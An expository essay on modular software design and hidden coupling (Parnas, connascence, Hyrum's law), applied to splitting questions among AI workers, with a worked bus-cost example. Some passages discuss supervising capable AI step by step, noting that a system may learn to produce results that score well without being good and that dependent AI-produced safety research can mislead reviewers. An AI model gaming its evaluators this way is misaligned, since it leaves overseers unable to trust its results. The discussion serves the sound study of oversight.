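# Interface contracts and hidden coupling in software, and what they teach about dividing reasoning tasks

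## Modules, subquestions and workers who see only part of the task

Modular programming divides a computer program into parts that different people can write, test and change separately. Large programs need it because no single programmer can keep an entire operating system or an aircraft's flight software in mind. Each programmer works on one part and knows the others mainly from descriptions. A well-known weakness is that parts that work alone can fail when joined, often because one programmer relied on a fact about a colleague's part that nobody had written down. People who work with AI systems now face a similar difficulty when they split a large question into small ones, give each to a separate worker (often a separate run of a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text) and assemble the answers. Software engineers have divided work this way for more than fifty years, so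 their experience is a natural place to look for guidance.

David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, described a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". On this view, a stretch of code is a module because one person or team is responsible for it. Parnas listed the benefits that people expected from modules: separate groups could work with little communication, which would shorten development; a team could change one module drastically without changing the others; and a newcomer could study the system one module at a time. These benefits depend on where the designer draws the boundaries, and Parnas wanted them drawn around design decisions that were likely to change.

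Programmers often use the word "interface" narrowly, for the names of the functions that one module offers to others and the format of the data that passes between them. Britton, Parker and Parnas gave it a wider sense in *A Procedure for Designing Abstract Interfaces for Device Interface Modules*, while redesigning the flight software of the US Navy's A-7 aircraft. They defined the interface between two programs as the set of assumptions that each programmer has to make about the other program in order to show that his own is correct. Those assumptions include the order in which events may happen, the behaviour to expect when something goes wrong, and the "meaning and limits of information exchanged". For instance, one of the A-7's sensors calculates altitude from air pressure, assuming that the pressure at sea level is 29.92 inches of mercury. A programmer who does not know about that assumption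 can receive a properly formatted number and still misjudge the aircraft's height on a day when the sea-level pressure is different. In this wider sense, an interface is everything that the maker of one part learns, or may rely on, about another part.

### Dividing a question

Factored reasoning divides a question in the same way. Someone splits the question into subquestions, separate workers answer them in separate contexts, and someone combines the answers. A worker's context is the information available to that worker. For a language model, this is the text it receives, so a model given only its own subquestion has no access to the original question or the other answers.

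The idea owes much to the research organisation Ought, which called it factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the term for mechanisms that break sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", done by contributors who "don't know the big picture". The same page describes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a hard question, with help from up to 100 assistants. The assistants are copies of you who also have 15 minutes each, but they work so fast that their answers seem to arrive at once. You could do more with them than alone. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree of short efforts could solve.

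The decomposer is the person or model that writes the subquestions. It can be the system's designer or the system itself while it is running, since splitting a task is one more subtask, as Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) observes. The decomposer sees the whole question and must judge in advance what a worker who doesn't see it will need. Models sometimes fail to do this, and *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports subquestions that nobody could answer without further context.

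The correspondence with software is fairly direct. In the terms used below, an implementation is the code inside a module, and an integration test runs the joined modules.

| Software | Factored reasoning |
|---|---|
| Module | Subquestion |
| Interface | Wording of the subquestion, plus the format required for its answer |
| Implementation | The reasoning behind an answer |
| Integration test | A check of the combined answer |

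The analogy between modules and subquestions is looser in some places than in others. Many programming languages automatically reject a badly formed request from one module to another before the program runs, and an integration test at least produces behaviour that an engineer can observe. A subquestion in plain English gets no such automatic check, and many questions worth asking have no known correct answer to compare with the combined one. Owners also tend to revise modules for years, whereas a worker usually answers a subquestion once. Ease of later change therefore matters less for reasoning than Parnas's other benefits, that people can work separately and that a reader can understand one piece at a time.

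### Why supervisors want small steps

The second of these attracts people who want to supervise capable AI. Ought's *The spectrum* distinguishes between judging a system by its results and judging it by how it reached them. Results are easier to judge when they arrive quickly, but nobody can wait several decades to check a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. A capable system may also learn to produce results that score well without being good. Ought uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of judging the steps instead. Engineers had no record of similar launches to go by, but they expected the telescope to work because it was built from well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

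Ought's example for reasoning is a person wondering whether to take iron supplements. The steps include finding the relevant studies and checking whether each one is a randomised trial, has an acceptably low risk of bias, and studied a population similar to that person. A supervisor with no opinion about iron can check any of these steps. This is a considerable advantage when the machine doing the work is much more capable than the supervisor, because the supervisor never has to judge the whole argument at once.

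This only works if each step means something by itself. Ought contrasts its approach with MuZero, an AI system that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. MuZero has three networks, one of which appears to model how the game unfolds. Its developers trained all three together to maximise reward, so no single network has to capture anything a person could interpret. A supervisor who inspected the networks one by one could not rely on their names in a diagram to tell what each one does.

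Even when the steps are meaningful, each extra check adds a chance of rejecting a true claim. A reviewer who wrongly rejects one sound item in a hundred will get through 60 sound items without a mistake only about 55 percent of the time, if the mistakes are independent. Small checks can still be better than one large check if each is sufficiently easier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person with limited time and attention who questions a much stronger AI and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. They prove that, under this condition, a series of small checks can come with guarantees against both accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one, in cases where a single check of the whole with the same total effort does not. In their worked example of matrix multiplication, which uses assumed levels of difficulty,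 five small randomised checks have the guarantee and redoing the full multiplication does not.

In another of their examples, a conference organiser checks a schedule for conflicts by testing one randomly chosen requirement for speakers and rooms. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule has a conflict, the test will expose it with a probability of at least 1/*J*. A conflict is a relation between entries, so a review of each talk separately would not find it. The organiser's test can catch it because somebody has already put that relation on the list of requirements. If the list omits a dependency between two parts, a review can pass every item and still miss a problem that the guarantee does not cover.

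Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider how bad this can get in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They examine plans to have AI agents research whether a more advanced AI is safe to deploy. Humans might check the easier subtasks and use those judgments to answer the main question. But suppose the agents produce ten papers that each give evidence that the new system is safe, and all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose also, for illustration, that each paper has a one in five chance of being misleading. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. If whether they mislead depends entirely on the shared theory, the chance is one in five. A reviewer can find every paper reasonable and still be far too confident that the system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues conclude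 that existing methods of supervision by decomposition do not handle such dependencies satisfactorily when they recombine the parts. They add that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing papers in pairs would not be enough to find the dependency.

Ought's definition requires tasks to be only "mostly" independent, so some dependence between them can remain. Supervising an AI step by step can work only if that dependence is small or visible to somebody.

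### The bus question

Shared theories and linked uncertainties are complicated cases, but a dependency can do the same damage in a simple sum with no uncertainty.

A city's transport agency is about to replace its 200 diesel buses. A new diesel bus costs $500,000 and an electric one $750,000. The agency wants to know whether buying electric would pay off over 12 years, without discounting (counting a dollar for less the later it arrives). It thinks in today's prices and takes for granted that the answer will use them too. The figures are illustrative.

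The decomposer splits the question into two branches, each consisting of a subquestion and a worker to answer it. Branch A asks how much more 200 electric buses cost to buy than 200 diesel ones. Branch B asks how much the electric buses would save on fuel over 12 years. The worker on Branch A multiplies 200 by $250,000 and reports an extra cost of $50 million. The worker on Branch B finds that the savings come to $4.0 million a year at current fuel prices. From here there are two reasonable ways to go on. B can multiply by 12 and report $48 million. Or B can reason that prices will rise, assume inflation of 3 percent a year from the first year onward, and add up the sums that the agency would actually avoid paying:

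$4.0 million × (1.03 + 1.03² + … + 1.03¹²) ≈ $58.5 million

The decomposer subtracts A's figure from B's. With the first version of B's answer, the electric buses lose $2 million. With the second, they appear to gain $8.5 million, and the agency buys them. Each of B's answers is correct under its own reading of the subquestion, and A's answer is correct too, but the second result is the wrong answer to the agency's question. Because the true result is so close to zero, inflation of 0.7 percent a year, rather than 3 percent, would be enough to turn the loss into an apparent gain.

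The second total is consistent as a count of dollars going out and coming in, because the agency pays the $50 million at once and inflation doesn't change that figure. But it gives a dollar saved in the twelfth year the same value as a dollar spent today, when 3 percent inflation would have reduced its purchasing power to about 70 cents. The agency therefore can't use this total to judge whether the buses pay for themselves in today's prices.

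Economists know this mistake well. They call amounts in the money of each year nominal, and amounts adjusted to constant purchasing power real. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), which sets US government guidelines for such analyses, allows either but prohibits mixing them: "Nominal and real values must not be combined in the same analysis." The 1992 text is in force because the office's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked a 2023 replacement and restored it. The circular also calls for discounting nominal amounts at a nominal rate, which includes expected inflation. That would have corrected the bus calculation, because discounting B's inflated savings at 3 percent a year turns each of them back into $4.0 million, and the total back into $48 million. But the agency in the bus example ruled out discounting, so no later step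 removes the inflation.

The rule against mixing price bases applies to the two figures together. B cannot follow it alone, because B does not know that Branch A exists, let alone which prices it uses. A supervisor who checks the answers one at a time cannot detect a mismatch either. The supervisor will see that $58.5 million is a sound estimate of what the agency would save, given B's subquestion and arithmetic, and will approve it. The price basis is part of what the number means, so it belongs to the interface in Britton and colleagues' wide sense of the word, but the subquestion does not state it.

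Institutions that receive many such calculations tend to settle the point beforehand. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis for the BUILD Discretionary Grant Program* (2026), a briefing for applicants seeking federal money for transport projects, recommends 2024 as the base year for all cost and benefit data. The department also asks applicants to show their total capital costs in nominal, real and discounted real dollars, so that a reader can tell which is which.

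## Information hiding as the criterion for where to divide

Once somebody has split the bus calculation into purchase costs and fuel savings, telling everyone which base year to use protects it. The agency could also split the calculation so that only one worker has to think about prices. Parnas's 1972 paper is about this kind of choice. Parnas observed that textbooks already recommended dividing programs into modules but usually gave no criteria for doing it, and that the systems people cited as examples of trouble were highly modular.

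Parnas's main example is a program that produces a keyword-in-context index. Such an index lists each title once under every word in it, so a reader who remembers only one word can still find the title. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, which Parnas calls a circular shift. "Trains in Winter" becomes "in Winter Trains" and then "Winter Trains in". The program then prints all the versions, including the originals, in alphabetical order.

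A good programmer could write Parnas's example program in a week or two. In a 1971 version of his paper, Parnas called it "a poor example" because nobody needs modules for so small a job. He treated it as a large project anyway, because a real large project would not fit in a paper.

### Two divisions of one program

The conventional division follows the order of the work. Input reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word (a fixed-size unit of memory). Circular Shift makes a table of where each shifted line starts, so that the program doesn't have to store each shifted line in full. Alphabetizing sorts this table, Output prints the index from it, and Master Control runs the other four in turn. Each module is small and simple, and Parnas's small-scale experiments suggested that most programmers would choose roughly this division. However, the modules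 exchange information through tables in memory, so the programmers must agree on the exact layout of every table before any of them can start.

Parnas's alternative begins with a list of design decisions that are difficult or likely to change. Each module hides one of these decisions from the others, which is what he meant by information hiding. A new module, Line Storage, holds the text, and only its programmer needs to know how. Other modules access the text through functions such as CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character c of word w in line r. If "Trains in Winter" is line 1, CHAR(1, 3, 1) returns "W". Circular Shifter has a similar function for the shifted lines, so programmers can write the other modules as if a full list of shifted lines existed, whether or not the program stores one. Alphabetizer's function ITH(i) returns the position in that list of the line that comes i-th alphabetically.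 Input, Output and Master Control do the same work as before but use these functions.

Both divisions can use the same algorithms and memory layout, and Parnas pointed out that the two systems might even be identical once assembled into code the machine can run. They would still differ in who is responsible for what, and in how much each programmer has to know about the others' work. Those differences matter to people who write, change or read the program.

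To compare the divisions, Parnas asked what would happen if somebody reversed five of the original decisions.

| Change | Modules affected when dividing by step | Modules affected when dividing by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping all the lines in memory | All five | Line Storage |
| Stop packing four characters into a machine word | All five | Line Storage |
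| Write out the shifted lines instead of keeping a table of where they start | Circular Shift, Alphabetizing, Output | Circular Shifter |
| Spread the sorting over time instead of finishing it first | Alphabetizing, Output | Alphabetizer |

In both divisions, a new input format affects only Input. When a job is too large for memory, the way the text is stored has to change. Programmers who have divided by step then have to rewrite every module, because every module reads the stored text directly. The same happens if they stop packing characters, which they might do on small jobs to save time. Writing out the shifted lines can be better when the index is small or the memory large, but this would replace a table that Alphabetizing and Output both rely on. Changing when the sorting takes place causes trouble because Output expects a finished, sorted table. In Parnas's alternative, a programmer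 who calls ITH can't tell when the sorting takes place. Aldrich adds in *Design Analysis*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University course slides, that changing the time of sorting might affect Master Control too.

Parnas chose both the changes and the division that handles them, so the table is an illustration, not a test. The method also depends on guessing correctly what will change. Parnas (2002) admits in *The Secret History of Information Hiding* that this is hard. He had expected some facts to change, then learned of fundamental reasons why they wouldn't. Designers can also treat something as permanent when it isn't, such as the length of a local phone number.

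Parnas's other two arguments concern independent work and comprehensibility. Programmers who divide a program by step have to design the tables together, which is a major part of the job. If they divide it by hidden decision instead, they mainly have to agree on the names of functions and the number and type of their inputs, so they can start working separately much earlier. In the 1971 version of the paper, Parnas also hoped there would be "little regret afterward that there had not been more communication". A newcomer to the step-based program can't understand the Output module without knowing something about three others, because parts of the tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas thought his alternative avoided this problem, but called that his "subjective judgment".

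Parnas writes in the paper that it is "almost always incorrect" to begin dividing a program into modules from a flowchart, a diagram of the steps in the order they happen. He supported this with the example of a translator for a small programming language, which can be either a compiler, which converts a whole program before running it, or an interpreter, which carries out the program as it goes. He found that one set of modules, each hiding a decision such as how to search or how to represent the data, would work for both. The usual division into processing steps would not have, because compilers and interpreters follow different steps.

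### The napkin and the class

Parnas had come to this view while working at the electronics company Philips. Over lunch, a colleague who was building a compiler asked the database expert what it meant to open a file. On a napkin, the expert drew a control block, a table of data that the database used. The compiler team copied the napkin and filed it. Later the control block changed, nobody updated the napkin, and the two products didn't work when the company joined them. Parnas had objected at the time but couldn't suggest anything better, because the compiler team did need some information. In *Modularization by Information Hiding*, a set of lecture slides, Parnas says the two men should have shared a module that hid the control block, and exchanged only the specification of its interface.

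Parnas tried this in a software engineering course. He divided a project into five modules and the class into five groups of four. Each member of a group wrote the same module using a different method, which made 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations possible. Parnas picked 25 at random, and eventually they all ran. The students didn't know which combinations he would pick, so they could rely only on the interface descriptions. He credited the success to the way he had divided the project, and thought the same style of specification would have failed with conventional modules. He doesn't mention a class that tried conventional modules, so it is hard to say how much the division helped.

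### An interface can say too much

Parnas also found a mistake in his own division of the index program. His specification of Circular Shifter fixed the order of the shifted lines. All the versions of line 1 came before those of line 2, and each line's versions began with the original, followed by the version with one word moved, and so on. No other module needed this order. It would have been enough to specify that every version is in the list, none appears twice, and a function can identify the original line.

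The extra promise prevents a programmer from producing the shifted lines already in alphabetical order, which would leave Alphabetizer with nothing to do and let ITH(i) simply return i. The specification requires "Trains in Winter" to come before "in Winter Trains", and alphabetical order would reverse them. Parnas classed the extra promise as a design error. An interface that leaves out something the other programmers need can make the program fail, while one that promises too much rules out good ways of writing a module.

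Parnas took much longer to describe another flaw. In his lecture slides, he cites a "Major Flaw in my KWIC Index" (KWIC stands for "key word in context") as an example of how assumptions go unnoticed, without identifying the flaw. According to the 2002 account, he wrote every module knowing that the data were strings of strings, meaning lines made up of words made up of characters. The program therefore sorts by repeatedly comparing words character by character. It would be faster to sort the words once, number them in alphabetical order, and then sort lines of numbers. If "in" is 1, "Trains" is 2 and "Winter" is 3, the three versions of the example line become 2 1 3, 1 3 2 and 3 2 1. With Parnas's interfaces, a programmer can't make this improvement inside a single module.

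By Parnas's account, someone had noticed the assumption only once in thirty years. It was visible in the interface, since CHAR takes the number of a line, a word and a character, but readers failed to see that it was a decision. Cunningham, in *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas*, gives a common version of the principle, under which several modules may share knowledge that is unlikely to change. The structure of a line of text seems to be such knowledge. Parnas concluded that hiding information can be useful even when it is unlikely to change, because doing so leaves room for better algorithms.

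### Brooks's concession and the value of options

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360, was a prominent opponent of information hiding. Every programmer on his project received a copy of the whole project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages, and in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* he dismissed Parnas's idea as a "recipe for disaster". Brooks (1995) reversed his view in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, writing that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." He had come to think that information hiding was the only way to raise the level of software design.

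Brooks credited Parnas's method with being robust under change, but he still thought that hiding the other side of an interface leads to bugs, because programmers can't look there to find out exactly what the interface means. This is much what happened with the buses.

Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, put a value on robustness under change by treating a modular design as a set of options in the financial sense. Its owner has the right, but not the obligation, to replace a module if a better one comes along. The value of a module's options depends on its technical potential (the counterpart of a financial option's volatility), the cost of running design experiments, and how visible the module is to other modules. The value of the whole system is approximately the sum of these values minus the cost of creating the modular structure.

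A small calculation shows why separate options are worth more. Suppose engineers redesign three modules, and each new version is equally likely to add $1 million of value or to lose $1 million. If the owner has to accept all three or none, the average gain is $0.75 million:

(1/8 × $3 million) + (3/8 × $1 million) = $0.75 million

If the owner can accept each one separately, each is worth half a million on average, or $1.5 million in all.

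Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, applied this theory to Parnas's index program and got results consistent with his conclusions. They described the two divisions with design structure matrices, which are square tables that list the same design decisions down the side and across the top, with a mark wherever the row's decision depends on the column's. When each module's decisions are listed together, marks within a module form a block on the diagonal, and marks outside the blocks show dependence between modules. For example, if module B's algorithm relies on module A's data layout, there is a mark outside the blocks. If the programmers first agree on an interface, A and B both depend on the interface instead, and the mark between them disappears. Clark and Baldwin use the term "design rule" for a decision, such as this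 interface, that the designers of other modules must obey. In Aldrich's matrices for the index program, each module has two to four dependencies in the division by step and one or two in the division by hidden decision.

People can get such a matrix wrong, even for a program this small. Cai and Sullivan (2004), in *Software Design Spaces*, wrote the index program's constraints in formal logic and had a computer work out the dependencies. In their definition, decision A depends on decision B if changing B can make the design inconsistent and changing A belongs to some set of repairs in which every repair is necessary. This analysis found dependencies that the earlier, hand-made matrices had missed. In the division by step, for example, Output depends on how Circular Shift stores its results.

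It also linked two decisions in Parnas's alternative that seemed independent: how Line Storage keeps the text, and whether Circular Shifter writes out the shifted lines. Suppose the input and the memory are both small, the text is packed in memory, and Circular Shifter writes the lines out. If the programmer of Line Storage then moves the text to disk, the design makes sense only for large inputs. But writing out all the shifted lines doesn't make sense with a large input and a small memory, so that decision has to change too. The calls between the modules don't show this link, because it comes from both decisions depending on the size of the input.

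Cai and Sullivan thought this link was arguably spurious, since large input normally leads a programmer to move text to disk, not the other way round. But they noted that the link could become real if the designer found disk storage too expensive and persuaded the customer to accept smaller inputs. The bus example has a real link of this kind, because branches A and B both depend on how the agency treats inflation, even though they never exchange anything.

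Cai and Sullivan's computers took about 24 hours to find every such link among the 20 decisions in Parnas's alternative. Cai and Sullivan also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as the number of decisions grows. The search covers only the decisions on the list, which left out the decision to treat the text as strings of strings.

### What carries over to questions

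The transport agency gains little from being able to change its calculation easily if it does the calculation only once. It gains something if it repeats the calculation when electricity prices change, or if it gets several answers to each subquestion and can tell which is best. If the subquestions were independent, the agency could choose the best answer to each one, as in the example of the three redesigned modules.

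Even a question with only one round of answers is subject to a kind of change, because the decomposer writes the subquestions before the workers have made their choices. A worker who might use either today's prices or inflated ones poses the same problem as a programmer who might change a memory layout. Parnas's class was in this position, since four versions of each module existed at the same time and the interface had to work with all of them. A decomposer can therefore ask, for each choice a worker might make, whether another worker or the person combining the answers would need to know about it. If so, the decomposer can either settle the choice in the subquestion's wording or give everything that depends on it to one worker.

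The need for independent work applies fully to reasoning tasks, where the conditions are stricter. Programmers who divide a program by processing step can meet to design the tables they share, but workers in separate contexts can't meet, so whoever divides the task has to make any joint decisions in advance.

Comprehensibility carries over too, and it is the benefit that supervisors of AI care about most, but Parnas had only his own judgment to support it. As in his point about identical programs, two divisions of a question can produce the same final answer even though only one lets a supervisor check the pieces one at a time. Comparing the final answers won't show which one that is.

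Information hiding can require many calls between modules, which is a bigger problem for reasoning than for software. Almost everything the index program does involves a call to Line Storage. Parnas worried that so many calls would slow the program down, and suggested that an assembler could copy short routines directly into the code that uses them. In a reasoning task, a worker who answers once and stops can't handle repeated calls, so the decomposer needs either a system that allows follow-up questions or a division in which each worker answers only once.

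### The bus question again

Branches A and B divide the bus question by step: find the extra cost, find the savings, then subtract. The choice of prices affects both figures, just as the memory layout affects every module in the step-based index program.

To divide by hidden decision, the decomposer starts by listing what is difficult or could reasonably go either way. One item is how much energy the buses will use. Another is how to compare money that the agency spends now with money that it saves later. Each goes to a different worker. The energy worker reports physical quantities, and the valuation worker does everything that involves money. With illustrative figures, it goes like this:

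1. The energy worker finds that 200 diesel buses would burn 4.8 million litres of diesel a year, and that 200 electric ones would use 16 million kilowatt-hours of electricity.
2. The valuation worker receives these quantities, the prices of the buses, and the instruction to use today's prices without discounting. At $1.25 a litre and 12.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the agency would save $6.0 million on diesel and spend $2.0 million on electricity, a net saving of $4.0 million a year.
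3. Over 12 years that makes $48 million, against an extra purchase cost of $50 million. The electric buses lose $2 million.

The energy worker's answer doesn't depend on what the agency thinks about inflation, or on whether the fuel prices include tax, a question the decomposer may never have considered. The valuation worker can still wrongly add inflation to the savings, but a supervisor can now catch the mistake by reading only one answer, because it contains both sides of the comparison. This arrangement loses some time, since the valuation worker has to wait for the energy figures or leave blanks for them.

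The decomposer could still specify too much, as Parnas did with Circular Shifter. A subquestion that asks for one annual figure, to multiply by 12, assumes that energy use is the same every year. If the batteries become less efficient with age, the energy worker cannot report that unless the subquestion asks for a figure for each year.

Other assumptions can go unchecked under both divisions. Perhaps some electric buses can't run a full day on one charge, and the agency needs 210 of them to replace 200 diesel ones. The ten extra buses would cost $7.5 million and raise the loss from $2 million to $9.5 million, even if the fleet used no more energy in total. The energy worker might well notice the problem while studying the routes. But the subquestion fixes the number at 200 and asks only for litres and kilowatt-hours, so the worker has nowhere to report it in the answer.

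## Hidden coupling between parts that look independent

Coupling is the degree to which one part of a system depends on another. Some coupling is visible in the declared interfaces. In Parnas's index program, anyone who reads them can see that other modules need functions from Line Storage. Hidden coupling is a dependency that the declared interfaces do not show. For example, the size of the agency's new fleet, and therefore its cost, depends on how far an electric bus can run on one charge, but neither worker's subquestion mentions range.

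Parnas wrote about such links in another 1971 paper, which a 2016 blog post of the same title, *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, quotes at length. He defined the connections between modules as the assumptions they make about each other. He called it "a highly dangerous oversimplification" to define them, as many people did, as the calls between modules, the values they pass, and the data they share. Under his definition, a module's owner can safely make only changes that violate none of the assumptions others have made about it, and can't tell which changes are safe without knowing those assumptions.

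Parnas thought good programmers caused much of the trouble because they use whatever information is available. One might notice that another module keeps its list in a certain order, and write faster code that relies on that order. The code then breaks when somebody changes the order. Parnas wanted to keep such information from programmers because he didn't expect them to ignore it. The blogger wondered whether Parnas would still object, in 2016, to letting other teams read a module's source code. Parnas replied in the comments that he would, and that those teams should get documentation of the interface instead. Another commenter complained that developers had started hiding information without documenting their interfaces.

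Without documentation, a programmer has to guess how another part works, and that guess is also an assumption. So people can create hidden coupling by knowing too little about another part as well as by knowing too much. For example, the worker who added inflation to the fuel savings knew nothing about the other branch.

### Two ways to grade coupling

Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, defined coupling as the strength of the association that a connection establishes between two modules. By their account, it is stronger when the interface is complicated or obscure, when one module refers to something inside the other instead of to the module as a whole, and when one module passes the other instructions as well as data. These two lines adapt an example of theirs:

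```
get_command(terminal, parse=True)
get_parsed_command(terminal)
```

Both lines fetch a command from a terminal and break it into its parts. In the upper line, the caller sets a switch that chooses which of two jobs the other module does, so the caller has to know something about how that module works. In the lower line, the caller passes only data to a module that does just one of the jobs.

Stevens and colleagues worried more about shared data. If several modules use the same block of variables, each becomes coupled to all the others, even if their work is unrelated. For *N* variables and *M* modules, Stevens and colleagues counted *N* × *M* × (*M* − 1) paths along which an error or a change could spread. Three modules that share 25 variables have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 such paths.

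Later writers developed these ideas into named levels of coupling. The table lists the levels from loose to tight, in the order used by Principles Wiki, with some definitions from *Modular Design*, a page of university course notes. The examples are from an imaginary program that calculates the costs of buses.

| Level | How two modules depend on each other | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One passes simple values to the other | Litres of diesel and the price per litre |
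| Stamp | One passes a whole record, and the other uses only part of it | A bus's full record, when only its mileage matters |
| Control | One passes a switch that affects what the other does | "Add inflation: yes or no" |
| External | Both use a simple global variable | One fuel price that any module can change |
| Common | Both use the same global data structure | A shared table of all prices |
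| Content | One depends on the other's inner workings | A figure taken from the middle of another module's calculation |

This scale is useful for comparing connections that somebody has already found. But Stevens and colleagues defined a connection as a reference to a label or address defined elsewhere, which is something visible in the code. Parnas had warned against definitions of this kind. Branches A and B of the bus question don't refer to each other, so they would have no coupling on this scale.

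Page-Jones (1992), in *Comparing Techniques by Means of Encapsulation and Connascence*, proposed a broader idea. Two pieces of software are connascent ("born together") if at least one possible change to the first would require a change to the second to keep the whole correct. Page-Jones gave this example:

```
int i;
i := 7;
```

Suppose one line of a program declares that *i* is a whole number and a later line sets it to 7. If a programmer renames *i* in the declaration, the other line needs the new name too, which is connascence of name. If the programmer declares *i* to be a character instead of a number, 7 is no longer suitable, which is connascence of type. Two elements may also have to agree on an algorithm, a position, a value or a meaning. *Connascence and Java*, a set of slides that draws on Page-Jones's later books, lists nine forms. Five are static, so a programmer can find them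 by analysing the code. The other four, such as timing, are dynamic and depend on what happens when the program runs.

Connascence doesn't require either element to refer to the other, so it applies to the bus question. If Branch A restated its cost in 2020 prices, Branch B would have to do the same for its savings. In Page-Jones's terms, the two figures have connascence of meaning.

Page-Jones also distinguished explicit connascence, which a simple text editor can reveal, from implicit connascence, which takes human skill to find. Suppose a program has a category for birds, and most kinds of bird in it have a "fly" function, but ostriches don't. A module that calls "fly" on any bird will work until it is given an ostrich. Page-Jones thought that implicit connascence probably cost the most in development and maintenance, and called for experiments to find out.

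Both definitions leave open which changes to consider. Beck (2022), in *Coupling*, says that two elements are coupled "with respect to a particular change". Renaming a function, for example, requires changing its callers, but changing how it works may not. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether two parts are independent without specifying which changes, and people are bound to leave some out.

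### Behaviour that nobody promised

Programmers also come to depend on behavior that a module's maker never meant to offer. Google's *Software Engineering at Google* calls this Hyrum's law, after the engineer Hyrum Wright. Once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", even those not in the contract.

The book's example is a hash table, a common way to store items so that a program can find them quickly. If you put in five words and print them, they may come out as durian, carrot, apple, eggplant, banana. Most programmers know not to rely on this order. But if it stays the same from day to day, some of them will write programs that depend on it, and those programs will break when somebody improves the table. Some languages shuffle the order on purpose to prevent this, but programmers have used the shuffling as a source of random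 numbers, so removing it would break their programs too.

Warning users that a behaviour may change doesn't necessarily stop them from depending on it. Google's engineers introduced a hash function called GoodFastHash and wrote in a comment that they might change its algorithm from time to time. According to Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, code that depended on the existing behaviour accumulated anyway, including tests that needed a stable order. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) surveys a more forceful approach. The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, deliberately vary behaviour they haven't promised, so that code that relies on it fails early.

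A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing data across many computers, described a case of hidden coupling in a comment on *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*. The Java specification doesn't require an output stream to be safe when several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) write to it at once. Hadoop's stream happened to be safe, and a database called HBase relied on that. When Hadoop's developers released an encrypted version of the stream without this property, HBase broke. They decided that the property had become part of the interface, documented it, and added it to the encrypted version. The developer also worried about lists of files, which happen to be sorted although nobody decided that they should be.

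Hyrum's law applies to interfaces that many people use over a long time. In factored reasoning, the answer to a subquestion often has one user, who reads it once, so such dependencies should be less of a problem. They could still appear if workers read one another's full reasoning instead of only the answers.

### The assumptions that come with a part

Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995), in *Architectural Mismatch*, describe the problems their team at Carnegie Mellon University had in building Aesop, a system that generates tools for software designers. They planned to assemble much of it from four existing packages: a database called OBST, a toolkit for graphical interfaces called InterViews, and two communication mechanisms, SoftBench and the Mach RPC Interface Generator (MIG). All four were written in C or C++, had source code available, and had been used in several projects. The team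 expected the work to take six months and one person-year, but it took two years and nearly five person-years. The resulting system was slow, and at first took several minutes to save a simple diagram of about 20 objects.

The team traced almost all of its problems to conflicting assumptions, nearly all of them unstated, and sorted these into four kinds.

| What the assumption was about | Example from Aesop | Consequence |
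|---|---|---|
| The components | SoftBench, InterViews and MIG each had their own event loop, which waits for events and decides what to run next | The team had to take apart and modify the InterViews loop, and ran out of time to change MIG's |
| The connectors between them | SoftBench sent data as text and MIG used simple C structures, but Aesop's tools mainly used pointers to objects | Translation slowed down every call to the database |
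| The overall structure | OBST's designers expected the tools that used it to work independently | Tools that worked together could block each other, so the team wrote a new transaction manager |
| The construction process | Each package's build process treated everything else as ordinary program code | The team had to process and combine the packages in a particular order, and small changes meant long rebuilds |

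OBST's designers assumed that tools would work independently, much as someone who divides a question into subquestions assumes that each can be answered separately. The database treated any two tools active at the same time as conflicting, but in Aesop one tool could pass part of its work to another.

This is the team's own account of a single project, and they admitted that they may have been poor system builders, though they doubted it. They had the source code and knew the languages, but this didn't prevent the problems. In a sequel with the same main title, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) wrote that standards for documenting such assumptions had improved, but that few people used them. They also noted that a mismatch is relatively easy to observe once a system is running, which is a reason to build a rough version of the whole system early.

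### Clues in the history of changes

A system's change history can reveal some hidden coupling. Programmers save their work in commits, each a set of related edits. If two files often change in the same commit, they are probably linked, even if neither refers to the other. Researchers call this co-change, evolutionary coupling or logical coupling.

*Applications of Multi-view Learning Approaches for Software Comprehension* (2019) treats files that developers added, deleted or modified in the same commit as having changed together. It leaves out commits with more than 30 files, which would add noise. A tool can then derive rules from the remaining commits. If developers changed file A in 20 commits, and 16 of these also changed file B, the tool can suggest checking B the next time someone edits A, because 80 percent of the commits that changed A also changed B. That figure would mean little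 if B changed in 80 percent of all commits anyway, so analysts also compare it with the rate expected by chance.

*GitCF* (2026) gives an example of what such a tool is supposed to catch. HBase developers upgraded a library and overlooked a rule elsewhere that restricted which versions were allowed. *GitCF* also cites a study in which the number of these links formed during a period of development correlated positively with the number of defects. The correlation doesn't show that the links caused the defects, since frequently edited code might well have more of both.

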